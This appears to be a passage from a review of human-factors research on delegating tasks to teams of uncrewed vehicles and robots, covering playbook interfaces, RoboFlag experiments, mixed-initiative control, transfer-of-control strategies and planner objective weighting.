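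Whitlow and colleagues' most unusual idea concerned brittleness, the tendency of automation to fail in situations its designers did not foresee. Designers often know that a factor matters but have no data on it. Whitlow and colleagues wanted the model to include such factors anyway, so the software could list, next to each decision, what it had left out. An operator who saw "enemy deception" on that list could apply their own knowledge of the enemy. Whitlow and colleagues offered these design proposals as a vision and did not test them.

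### Admitted limits

Operators could not define new top-level plays in the prototype. Miller and colleagues wrote that an operator could in principle build one from existing pieces or from scratch, but they had not implemented this. Missions that fit none of the existing plays were therefore not covered. The Pilot's Associate had a similar gap, but the playbook's operator could at least see that the menu had no suitable entry.

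The prototype was also limited to planning missions before takeoff, so its version of airfield denial always began with aircraft on the ground. If an operator wanted to assign the mission to a drone already circling nearby, the software would have to recognize that the takeoff was unnecessary. In 2005 Miller called this one of the team's current challenges and was developing a playbook for directing mixed teams of vehicles in real time.

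The sports metaphor also makes it easy to overlook how much teammates share beyond the plays. In his 2014 paper, Miller notes that a captain who calls a Hail Mary needn't forbid the players to shoot the opposing team, because everyone on the field already shares the rules of football and of society. Machines lack most of this background, though some control systems include a little of it, such as a rule that a drone returns to a set point when it loses its radio link. Miller wanted playbooks to check orders against rules like these and, for example, give a warning before starting an order that would leave an aircraft short of fuel. He thought a full and consistent set of such rules would be as hard to build as common sense.

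The early playbook work mainly lacked evidence. In 2002, Miller and colleagues gave reasons to expect better situation awareness, a more balanced workload and better performance, but they had no simulation rich enough to test these benefits with human operators. In 2005, Miller still described the work as proof of concept, spread over separate systems, and said no one had rigorously evaluated whether it improved performance. He also warned that a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves. The first experiments on playbook-like interfaces were under way by then. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues reported on operators who directed teams of robots in a game called RoboFlag.

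## Experiments on how much detail the operator should control

RoboFlag simulates capture the flag between two teams of robots, with one person directing a team. In the 2005 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents by setting waypoints, calling plays, or both. In this simple form of playbook, calling a play started a pre-programmed behavior, such as circling in defense or patrolling the border, whereas the F-16 prototype had worked out a new plan for each mission. The experiments therefore tested the operator's freedom to choose how detailed an order should be, and they give little evidence about planning software.

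### Plays, waypoints or both

In the first of three experiments, participants could not predict whether an opponent would attack or defend. Under those conditions, the delegation interface raised the rate of mission success and shortened the missions. An operator who discovers halfway through a game that the opponent is attacking must redirect several robots quickly, and calling a play takes much less work than setting new waypoints for each robot.

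In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they rated their workload slightly higher than participants with less choice did. The performance result is the clearest support in the series for Miller's argument that a supervisor should be able to give instructions at any level of detail, while the workload ratings are a first sign that this freedom can make the job more demanding.

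The third experiment separately varied how abstract an order could be and how many robots one order could cover. An order could be a waypoint, a play, or a "superplay", which combined several plays into an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy for a group. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes the eight resulting interfaces.

| Interface | What the operator could order | Robots covered by one order |
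|---|---|---|
| Individual waypoint | Movement to a point | One |
| Individual play | A play | One |
| All waypoint | Movement to a point | The whole team |
| All superplay | A superplay | The whole team |
| Select waypoint | Movement to a point | As many as the operator chose |
| Select play | A play | As many as the operator chose |
| Select superplay | A superplay | As many as the operator chose |
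| Select-select | Any of the three | As many as the operator chose |

Participants used these interfaces with either four or eight robots. With four, they performed better on the flexible interfaces, which are the last four in the table. With eight, the advantage disappeared. Workload ratings were higher with eight robots than with four, and higher on the three interfaces that offered only waypoints than on the four that offered only plays or superplays.

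Because the teams were always equal, an operator with eight robots also faced eight opponents, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from directing twice as many robots and how much from watching twice as many opponents. Another RoboFlag experiment, with 12 paid participants, gave the operator either more or fewer robots than the opponent, with a flexible or a restricted interface. Both the number of robots and the type of interface affected how well the operator and the robots worked together.

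### Why plays alone were slow

Plays spare the operator effort but do not always save time. In *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, 2006), 12 participants played RoboFlag with 4, 6 or 8 robots and five interfaces, which included waypoints alone, plays alone and a free choice between them. Missions took longer with plays alone than with waypoints alone. Free choice shortened missions, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance. With only 12 participants, this could easily happen even if the gain were real but modest.

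The RoboFlag researchers attributed the trouble with plays to brittleness, particularly in timing. Suppose the opponent's defenders drift to one side and leave the flag open for two seconds. An operator with waypoints can send the nearest robot through the gap. An operator with only plays can see the gap too but has no command to attack immediately, so a robot that is circling in offense will keep circling until the program's own conditions for an attack are met.

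Participants found the waypoint-only interfaces more tiring, but they finished more slowly with only plays. An operator who has both can use plays for the robots doing routine tasks and waypoints for the one robot whose timing matters.

Squire and colleagues also measured how quickly participants changed strategy. People respond more slowly when they switch tasks than when they repeat the same one, and psychologists call the difference a switch cost. Participants showed a switch cost when they changed their robots' strategy, and it was smaller with the flexible interface than with the one that offered only fixed automation.

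A later RoboFlag study, *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), found the same pattern with teams of four and eight robots. Participants were faster when they repeated an action than when they chose to switch to a different one, and switching took longer under high automation than under low. The number of robots did not affect the extra time switching took.

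A likely reason for the slower switches is that a play lets the operator stop following the individual robots. The operator then has to find out where they are before changing strategy, whereas an operator who has just placed each robot by hand already knows. The interface may not account for all of the delay. Participants decided for themselves when to switch, so the extra time probably includes the time they needed to notice that the old strategy was failing.

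Switch costs matter most when the situation changes often. An operator who sets up a patrol and leaves it alone for an hour can ignore a delay of a second or two, but in a game of capture the flag or in a fight, the delay comes when the operator has the least time to spare.

### When flexibility becomes a burden

The result with eight robots needs a different explanation, because switch costs did not rise with team size. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that choosing among the options had itself become too much work. For every order on the select-select interface, the operator must choose a waypoint, a play or a superplay, and then the robots that should receive it. An operator can pick 15 different groups from a team of four and 255 from a team of eight. Nobody considers all of them, but the larger team offers many more sensible ways to divide the work.

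Furukawa, who had taken part in the experiment, tested the idea with a simulated operator. He divided the operator's work into recognizing the situation, deciding and acting, and estimated how long each step took and how heavily it loaded the operator's eyes, ears, hands and thinking. His main assumptions were that deciding took longer when the interface offered more options, and that the operator sometimes had to correct an order, with a probability that depended on the kind of order and the number of robots. For interfaces that let the operator choose the group, he set this probability at 0.2 for waypoints, 0.1 for plays and 0.05 for superplays with four robots, and doubled each figure for eight. He then ran 1,000 simulated minutes of play for each of the eight interfaces at each team size.

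The simulated workload was high on the select-select interface, especially with eight robots, and the overall pattern resembled the participants' ratings. The main exceptions were the two interfaces that commanded the whole team at once, for which the simulation predicted far less workload than people had reported. Furukawa had assumed that operators would need to intervene less often with those interfaces, and removing that assumption brought the simulation closer to the ratings.

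The simulation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Furukawa built the burden into the model by assuming that more options meant slower decisions and that more robots meant more corrections. He also adjusted the model after seeing where it was wrong. These assumptions can produce the pattern in the ratings, but other assumptions might do so too.

One rival explanation is that flexibility became less useful as the team grew. In earlier RoboFlag work, operators with fewer robots, facing an equally strong opponent, had more trouble when they could use only plays. One badly timed robot is a quarter of a team of four but only an eighth of a team of eight, where another robot may be close enough to take the opening. Plays alone may therefore have become good enough at eight robots, even if choosing had remained easy. The workload ratings favor Furukawa's account, but both effects could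 have contributed.

Either way, the decision to offer more choice comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the share of orders for which the ready-made play is a poor fit, *s* the seconds that a more detailed order would save in those cases, and *d* the extra seconds that having a choice adds to every order. Flexibility saves time when

*p* × *s* > *d*

Suppose one play in five fits badly (*p* = 0.2) and a precise order would then save ten seconds (*s*). Letting the operator choose between the two is worthwhile if the choice adds less than two seconds (*d*) to each order. Larger teams can raise *d* by adding options and lower *s* because each robot matters less. Better plays reduce *p*, which makes the extra control less valuable on average, but no less valuable when a play does fit badly.

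Adaptive automation is one way to reduce the burden. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation in which a participant identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, planned routes for a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software identified the targets throughout. In another, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants in both conditions noticed more changes afterward, and reported less workload, than participants who did everything by hand. Those whose help depended on their performance noticed the most changes.

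That is evidence for adaptive automation, but the experiment had no condition in which participants could ask for the help themselves, so it does not show that the software chose better than they would have. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also point out that measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which may be too slow in battle. An overloaded operator could recover or be killed before the software had enough data to help.

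Operators may also use their freedom to intervene too often. Smithsonian Magazine reported on simulated battles that DARPA and the Army ran between units of a few hundred soldiers working with swarms of drones and robots. Soldiers' interventions in the robots' decisions slowed their units so much that they lost to units with less human involvement. An unnamed scientist quoted by Breaking Defense complained of "an unfortunate tendency for the humans to try to micromanage AI". The reports give no numbers, and they don't separate useless interference from checks that took time but prevented mistakes. A simulation that scores only who wins will tend to count both as delay. Still, the finding gives designers reason to doubt that an operator with access to every level of detail will use the lower levels only when necessary.

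### When the play does not fit

A play that looks suitable but isn't can do more damage than having no suitable play, because an operator who has only plays at least knows when none of them fits. Miller, Shaw, Parasuraman and colleagues studied this problem around 2010 and 2011, particularly whether people used to calling plays do worse in situations that the plays don't suit.

Research on decision aids shows how this could happen. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, found the most dangerous enemy, and picked a friendly unit to attack it. Some received only information about each possible pairing, such as the distance between the units. Others received recommendations, either a ranked list of every pairing, the best three, or the single best. The aid was right either 80 percent or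 60 percent of the time.

When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, and recommending only the best choice helped most. Recommendations also sped up decisions. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for participants who received recommendations, whether a full list or a single choice, but not for those who received only information. The drop was larger with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, presumably because participants had more reason to trust it.

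Like a recommendation, a play packages a whole solution and leaves out the alternatives. If plays affect operators the way recommendations do, a good library of plays could be more dangerous than a mediocre one when its plays are wrong for the situation, because the operator will have had less practice at rejecting them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who rely on decision aids may stop looking for options beyond those the machine offers. An operator using a playbook might then search the menu for the closest play when the right response was to give a few waypoints.

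The comparison is limited because Rovira's participants judged a machine's advice, while an operator who calls a play has already assessed the situation and chosen a response. Having done that work may help the operator notice sooner that the response is failing, though people also defend their own choices. An interface can help by showing the play alongside facts that affect whether it fits the situation, such as the current positions of enemy units.

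The experiment's results led Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo to recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information, but only a moderate level for decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable. Crocoll and Coury's 1990 study of air-defense targeting had also found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

### Assigning tasks to vehicles or to the team

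In the RoboFlag experiments, the operator usually had to say which robots an order was for. An experiment published in 2014 compared this arrangement with one that leaves the choice to the vehicles. In the vehicle-based version, the operator assigned each task to a particular uncrewed vehicle. In the task-based version, the operator listed the tasks, and the vehicles worked out among themselves who would do what. Operators performed better overall with the task-based version, and their performance held up better as the workload increased.

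The advantage under load is expected because directing vehicles one by one takes more work as the team grows. A new urgent task may also require the operator to rearrange several existing assignments. With a task list, the operator adds the urgent task and the software rearranges the assignments.

*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) reports similar results for operators whose robots had to explore an area and find targets in it. Performance and workload both suggested that exploration, and so navigation, limited how many robots a person could handle. Wang and colleagues recommended having software move and coordinate the robots while people searched the images and identified targets.

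These results seem to contradict those from RoboFlag, where operators did better when they could control movement themselves, but the difference may come from the missions. In a search, one route through a building is often about as good as another, and a robot that takes a slightly worse path loses a few seconds. In RoboFlag, an opponent tries to exploit each bad move, so the path and its timing can decide the game. Navigation is therefore a better candidate for automation when no enemy is reacting to the robots.

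Task-based control also has a drawback that may not show up in a total score. If the vehicles assign tasks among themselves, they may send the only one with a thermal camera to a job that any of them could do. An operator who expects to need the camera later must be able to reserve it. The 2014 comparison accordingly called for systems that let operators concentrate on the main goal but still take lower-level control when necessary, without a loss of performance.

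### A naval test of mixed delegation

The most recent study in this line, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), replaces the choice between plays and waypoints with a choice for each stage of a decision. The researchers, who worked at the Dutch research organization TNO with funding from the Dutch Ministry of Defense, designed interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. They began with an eight-level scale from NASA and gave its levels descriptive names.

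At level 4, task delegation, the software proposes tasks for the boats and the operator selects one. If the operator selects nothing within a set time, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. At level 5, play delegation, the software picks a play from a fixed set to suit the operator's goals and constraints, and the operator has a limited time to veto it. This reverses the original playbook, where the operator calls the play. At level 6, goal delegation, the operator sets goals, and the software generates tasks, starts the best one and reports it. The operator can intervene only after the task has begun. Van Tuijn and colleagues built and tested interfaces for levels 4 and 6 but did not test play delegation.

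Two experts in naval operations worked through a scenario in three steps, from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was the clear favorite throughout, since each had strengths in different situations. van Tuijn and colleagues then combined the two in a mixed pattern, which follows the observe, orient, decide and act stages that military planners use to describe decisions:

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator does |
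|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritizes sensor data | Opens detailed data when needed |
| Orient | Suggests what is happening and gives reasons | Checks the suggestion against unfiltered data |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and explains the ranking | Chooses one, or creates another that overrules the ranking |
| Act | Carries out routine maneuvers, such as keeping boats clear of each other | Approves safety-critical or escalatory actions |

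Two more experts evaluated the mixed pattern in a similar way, and their preferences again varied with the stage and context. Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that a mixture of levels reflects operational reality better than a single level. This agrees with Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's earlier argument that designers should set the level of automation separately for each stage of work.

This evidence is thin because only four people gave opinions about the interfaces, and nobody measured whether the interfaces helped them make faster or better decisions. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the claimed benefits of the mixed pattern, and they list its likely problems. Operators may lose track of who is in control. They may also rely too heavily on the software or step in too late, because it works so independently in the early stages. Mixing modes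 may also take developers more effort to build.

Their more detailed design for the last stage gives the operator less control than the mixed pattern it implements. The pattern requires human approval of every safety-critical or escalatory action, but the design lets the software act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. This moves the design from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale, because the operator's silence now counts as consent. An operator who is dealing with another boat when the countdown ends has approved an action without seeing it. The designers let critical tasks be locked to human approval before the mission, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode, but this lock protects little if the countdown can still approve the action.

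### How far the results carry over to trained crews

Most of these experiments measured people playing a game, and the researchers closest to RoboFlag were cautious about that. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, called the game "relatively simple" and the concept only partially validated. They wanted tactically realistic tests before anyone used the concept in battlefield systems, and named uneven workload and slow task switching as possible problems. They planned a test in which one operator would use two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a route for a convoy, while obstacles, lost communications and mechanical failures forced changes of plan.

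Comparisons made with students playing a game probably hold for trained crews when they depend on general limits of attention. There is no obvious reason to expect trained crews to change strategy as quickly as they repeat an order, or to find fifty waypoints less tiring than five plays. Training doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not remove it.

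The RoboFlag experiments do not establish that flexibility stops helping somewhere between four and eight vehicles. The limit could be higher for a crew that has rehearsed its plays for months and may hardly need to think about which one to call. Other duties would lower it, and two or three vehicles might overload a soldier under fire who could supervise eight in a quiet laboratory. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that radio traffic and local security severely limited soldiers' ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle, and they considered the benefits of delegation unproven under high workload and stress.

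In the 2014 comparison, people with video game experience performed better, but a small amount of experience was enough to produce the benefit. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a special population of gamers. Gaming experience does not replace knowledge of tactics, which a crew uses to recognize when a play is about to fail.

In *Evaluation of Playbook Delegation Approach in Human-Autonomy Teaming for Single Pilot Operations* (Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, 2021), 20 airline pilots tried a playbook meant for an airliner with one pilot. Pilots already follow procedures and divide tasks with a colleague, so they are better placed than students to judge whether calling a play suits their work. But each pilot managed only one aircraft, so the study could not address the hardest question from RoboFlag, which is what happens as the team grows. By 2018, trials of the IMPACT control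 station had already combined plays with a dozen simulated vehicles and a more realistic military task.

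## Operators and automated planners sharing decisions

The early playbook gave operators several ways to shape a plan before takeoff, but it left largely open who could change the plan once the vehicles were under way. Suppose four drones are watching a bridge overnight when a truck stops short of it and turns onto a side road. The drones could send one drone after the truck themselves, the operator could order it, or either could make the change. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, name these arrangements. In adaptive autonomy, as in adaptive automation, the machines make the change. In adjustable autonomy, as in adaptable automation, the supervisor makes it. Mixed initiative allows either to do so. Other researchers use "adjustable autonomy" for machines that decide for themselves when to hand a decision to a person.

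### A search with 200 robots

Hardin and Goodrich compared the three arrangements in a simulated search for five people lost in a wilderness. One participant supervised 200 robots. Ten belongings lay around each lost person as clues, mixed in with hundreds of unrelated objects. The participant had to judge every object the robots found.

Under adaptive autonomy, the robots swept the terrain in lines 30 meters apart, and the participant could not direct them. When the participant confirmed that an object belonged to a lost person, some robots switched to a close search around it until they found that person. Under adjustable autonomy, the participant drew search areas and assigned robots to them. A robot that finished its area stopped and waited unless the participant had given it permission to move on. Under mixed initiative, the participant could also assign areas, but idle robots chose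 their own and responded to confirmed clues without an order.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangement made no significant difference to finding people, even when there were twice as many distracting objects. For the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of noticing an object, which made human judgment more important. Differences then appeared:

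| Measure | Adaptive autonomy | Adjustable autonomy | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Lost people found | Fewest | Tied for most | Tied for most |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulator steps before the participant judged an object | 163 | 923 | 550 |

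When the robots worked autonomously, they covered the most ground but spent much of their effort where people were unlikely to be. Mixed initiative combined human judgment about where to look with robots that never stopped. Teams using it found no more people than teams using adjustable autonomy, so its clearest advantage over adjustable autonomy was that participants spent less time managing the robots and judged objects sooner. The first experiment suggests that the choice of arrangement matters little when the robots' sensors are good enough for a simple sweep to succeed.

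Some participants had a map that shaded the likely areas, one of which was wrong. The map barely raised the estimated probability of success under mixed initiative, from 56.9 to 57.5 percent. Hardin and Goodrich suspect that participants wasted the advantage by sending robots from far away when closer ones were free. The interference did little harm because the other robots kept searching in the meantime, but a team of four has far fewer robots to make up for it.

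Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had earlier tested an even smaller team. Eleven participants directed three robots chasing three opponents, while a game of Tetris interrupted them at random and kept them from watching. The robots stayed in contact with opponents most often in two versions where the operator could choose the robots' behavior and the robots could also change it themselves, for instance by following an opponent they came across. But tagging an opponent took two robots, and Goodrich and colleagues found that the team did not necessarily perform well when individual robots did.

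In a mixed-initiative project at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a helicopter crew guided several uncrewed aircraft by giving them tasks instead of flight paths. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) describes a planner that worked on the joint mission with the crew. Strenzke assumed that designers can hardly know in advance whether the crew or the planner is better suited to a given part of a problem, so either should be able to revise the plan or start carrying it out. Hardin and Goodrich, by contrast, had credited their result partly to people and robots being good at different things. Eight German Army aviators flew full simulated missions with and without Strenzke's planner, and judged its advice more useful than hindering. The group was too small for firm statistics, so the evidence is mainly the aviators' opinions.

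### When to ask and how long to wait

Mixed initiative still needs a rule for when the software should act and when it should ask the operator. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) uses an office system called Electric Elves to show how simple rules fail. Each member of a research group had a software agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. The agent learned from its user's past choices what to decide and when to leave the decision to the user.

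At first, an agent that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which the agent made the decision itself. One agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit ran out. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. That agent correctly applied a rule it had learned, but it did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

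Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that sets who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens if no answer comes. They write the five-minute rule as H(5)A: the human has five minutes to decide, then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that gains time by changing the team's arrangements, such as delaying a meeting once by 15 minutes. The change is itself disruptive, but may do less harm than a bad decision or leaving the attendees waiting.

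To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer by a given time, and how much each moment of waiting costs the team. If the operator's decision is worth *Q*ₒ, the software's is worth *Q*ₛ, and waiting until time *t* costs *W*(*t*), then asking and waiting no longer than *T* has an expected value of

Σ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*ₒ − *W*(*t*)] + *p*(no answer by *T*) × [*Q*ₛ − *W*(*T*)]

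where the sum runs over the possible answer times up to *T*. Scerri and colleagues use the continuous version, with an integral in place of the sum.

Suppose the operator's decision whether to follow the truck near the bridge is worth 10 and the software's is worth 4. The operator answers within the first minute with probability 0.5, in the second with probability 0.2 and in the third with probability 0.1. Because the truck is getting away, waiting lowers the decision's value by 1 after one minute, 3 after two and 7 after three.

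| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 4 | 4.0 |
| Ask, wait up to 1 minute, then decide | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 | 6.0 |
| Ask, wait up to 2 minutes, then decide | 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 | 6.2 |
| Ask, wait up to 3 minutes, then decide | 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) | 5.6 |

The software should ask the operator and wait two minutes for an answer. If the drone could climb and keep both the bridge and the truck in view, with less image detail, a longer wait might be worthwhile.

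Electric Elves chose among such strategies using a Markov decision process, a mathematical planning method. It ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of these decisions, which Scerri and colleagues describe as consistently sensible. Users still wanted a way to overrule the calculation, so the researchers let them set safety constraints that forbid or require certain actions by the agent, whatever the expected value. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes similar limits on the tools and resources that today's AI agents may use, and argues that agents should still respect the limits a user has chosen as they become more autonomous.

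Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to a group of many uncrewed aircraft and a few people. A small program carried each decision around the group until it obtained human input or made the decision itself. They reported only initial results.

The estimates are much harder to obtain for a military crew than in an office. Nobody has months of data on how fast a particular operator answers under fire, and a wrong decision may kill someone. The time limit also leaves the operator answerable for a decision the software made. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016), a concept paper written for a DARPA air-combat program, describes this as a double bind, in which the human is responsible for any failure while the automation has the authority to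 act. It recommends interfaces that let people see what the automation is about to do and redirect it, but reports no tests.

### Guiding a planner that assigns its own vehicles

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues at MIT tested a system that divided authority by type of decision. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, and the vehicles decided among themselves which vehicle would do each one. The vehicles could swap tasks without the operator's approval and keep working if they lost the link to the ground, but they could not start a new set of tasks until the operator had approved it. The operator also had to identify each target and approve every weapon release.

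The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each vehicle's bid on a task was the amount the task would add to the score of its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task. Vehicles only had to exchange bids, not their positions or routes, and the software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. If the operator dragged an extra task into the plan and the vehicles could not fit it in, the software removed it.

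Participants directed two search aircraft, a surface vessel and an armed aircraft to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. Cummings and colleagues compared participants who worked with the planner, and changed about 30 percent of its plans, with a single "perfectly obedient" operator who accepted every plan and never added a search. These participants found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator. They also covered up to 30 percent more ground when the planner proposed new plans every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when it did so every two minutes.

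People improved searching because they could see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send a vehicle there. Each vehicle looked only four waypoints ahead, because the work of calculating a search path grows exponentially with its length, so it tended to search nearby. People did not measurably improve tracking, which requires quick, exact calculation of when to revisit each target. The planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. People also didn't increase the number of hostile targets destroyed, since the software followed a simple rule to keep the armed aircraft near its target until the order came.

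The 50 percent figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who consistently reviewed the planner's proposals when prompted. Cummings and colleagues left the other 22 out of the comparison because they had performed worse. The study therefore shows how much a cooperative operator can add to this planner, but not that putting a person in charge of it will help on average. Cummings and colleagues note that operators who refuse to work with the automation can make the whole system perform worse.

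### How often to propose a new plan

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and so reduce the performance of the whole system. The planner in their study could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, far faster than anyone could usefully review one, so the researchers spaced its prompts 30, 45 or 120 seconds apart. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and worsened the vehicles' performance. Participants with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better.

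Longer intervals between plans helped the search because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the operator's next approval, which left the vehicles more spare time to explore. The interval therefore partly determines how the team spends its time. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), operators could set the interval. Most changed it, and they favored particular intervals regardless of the initial setting. More replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well, so no single interval can suit a mission whose priorities change.

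The planner could also prompt less often if it proposed a new plan only when that plan beat the current one by a larger margin. In the 50 percent experiment, a new plan had to score at least 10 percent better than the current one. Without a threshold, even a 1 percent gain counts as an improvement, though few operators would think it worth an interruption. None of these experiments compared different thresholds.

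### Changing what the planner values

An operator who keeps correcting a planner's proposals may disagree with how it scores them. The planner scores proposals with an objective function, a weighted sum of the factors its designers thought important. The designers normally fix the weights in advance. If the operator can change them during the mission, one adjustment can alter every later plan, much as a standing policy does.

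Suppose two drones must track a truck and search a valley. Drone A has the better camera and does both jobs better:

| | Tracking the truck | Searching the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drone B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With a weight *w*ₜ on tracking and *w*ₛ on searching, the two possible assignments score

A tracks, B searches: 0.9*w*ₜ + 0.3*w*ₛ

A searches, B tracks: 0.5*w*ₜ + 0.8*w*ₛ

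If both weights are 1, the scores are 1.2 and 1.3, so drone A searches the valley. The operator then learns that the truck may be carrying a missile and lowers the weight on searching to 0.05. The scores become 0.915 and 0.54, and the drones trade jobs without an order from the operator. This switch happens whenever the weight on tracking is more than 1.25 times the weight on searching.

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators of the MIT system choose which goals the planner prioritized. The five goals were covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selecting a goal set its weight in the planner's objective function to 1.0, and deselecting it set the weight to 0.05. Deselecting the goal of destroying targets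 set its weight to 0, because even a small weight could have led the planner to schedule an unauthorized attack. The researchers offered only on and off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. As a result, an operator could make tracking equal to searching or 20 times as important, but nothing in between.

Thirty participants each used one of three versions, with ten participants per version. One version had fixed weights, one let the operator select a single goal at a time, and one allowed any combination of goals. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one mission, the rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom force may be used) changed every five minutes.

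Overall, the three groups did equally well at covering ground, finding and tracking targets, and destroying hostile ones. Participants who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups and rated their own performance and confidence highest. At some points in the mission with changing rules, they replied to messages faster than participants with fixed weights, which suggests that they had spare attention.

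Selecting one goal at a time worked less well. These participants changed the weights an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine goals. They found more targets in the first five minutes of the mission in which the rules changed, when searching was the top priority. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did. All three had to select the destruction goal and then approve the launch, so requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching probably raised the chance of error, though they could not rule out poor training or design.

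Adjustable weights did not make the planner easy to understand either. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Clare and colleagues trained participants for about 45 minutes, and they note that future operators will probably also know little about how their planners work.

The flat performance scores may understate the value of adjustable weights. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before takeoff. The plans that scored best on target value and mission time came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants said afterward they had also considered risk and other factors that the score left out. If an experiment scores plans only on the designers' goals, operators who pursue other sensible goals will look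 like worse planners.

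## IMPACT, a play-calling control station for a dozen vehicles, 2013–2018

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio built a control station called IMPACT that combined play calling with planning during a mission. The first playbook could plan only before takeoff, and the MIT planner, which could divide work among vehicles during a mission, had no plays. With IMPACT, one operator called plays for a dozen simulated vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea. IMPACT followed an earlier AFRL interface called FLEX-IT, short for Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies.

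### FLEX-IT

FLEX-IT came out of a multi-year project by Christopher Miller and AFRL researchers. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) applied Miller's idea of delegation to a pilot directing several aircraft. Software of the time could not discuss a mission as a human subordinate can, so the team had to find a substitute for that conversation.

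AFRL's own experiments, several of which Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarize in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, suggested that this flexibility needed care. In one, participants planning routes for one or three simulated aircraft took longer when the software did more of the work, because they spent time checking an aid that was sometimes wrong. In another, participants assigned new photography tasks to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to carry them out. They finished both jobs faster when the software gave a similar amount of help with each than when it did most of one job and little of the other.

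A follow-on experiment with a heavier workload found the same advantage. Ruff and Calhoun attributed it to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. This raises a difficulty for Miller and Parasuraman's idea of setting the software's authority separately for every task, since people may find a very fine division of labor hard to remember. But the experimenters chose the settings in these studies, and operators who choose their own may keep better track of them.

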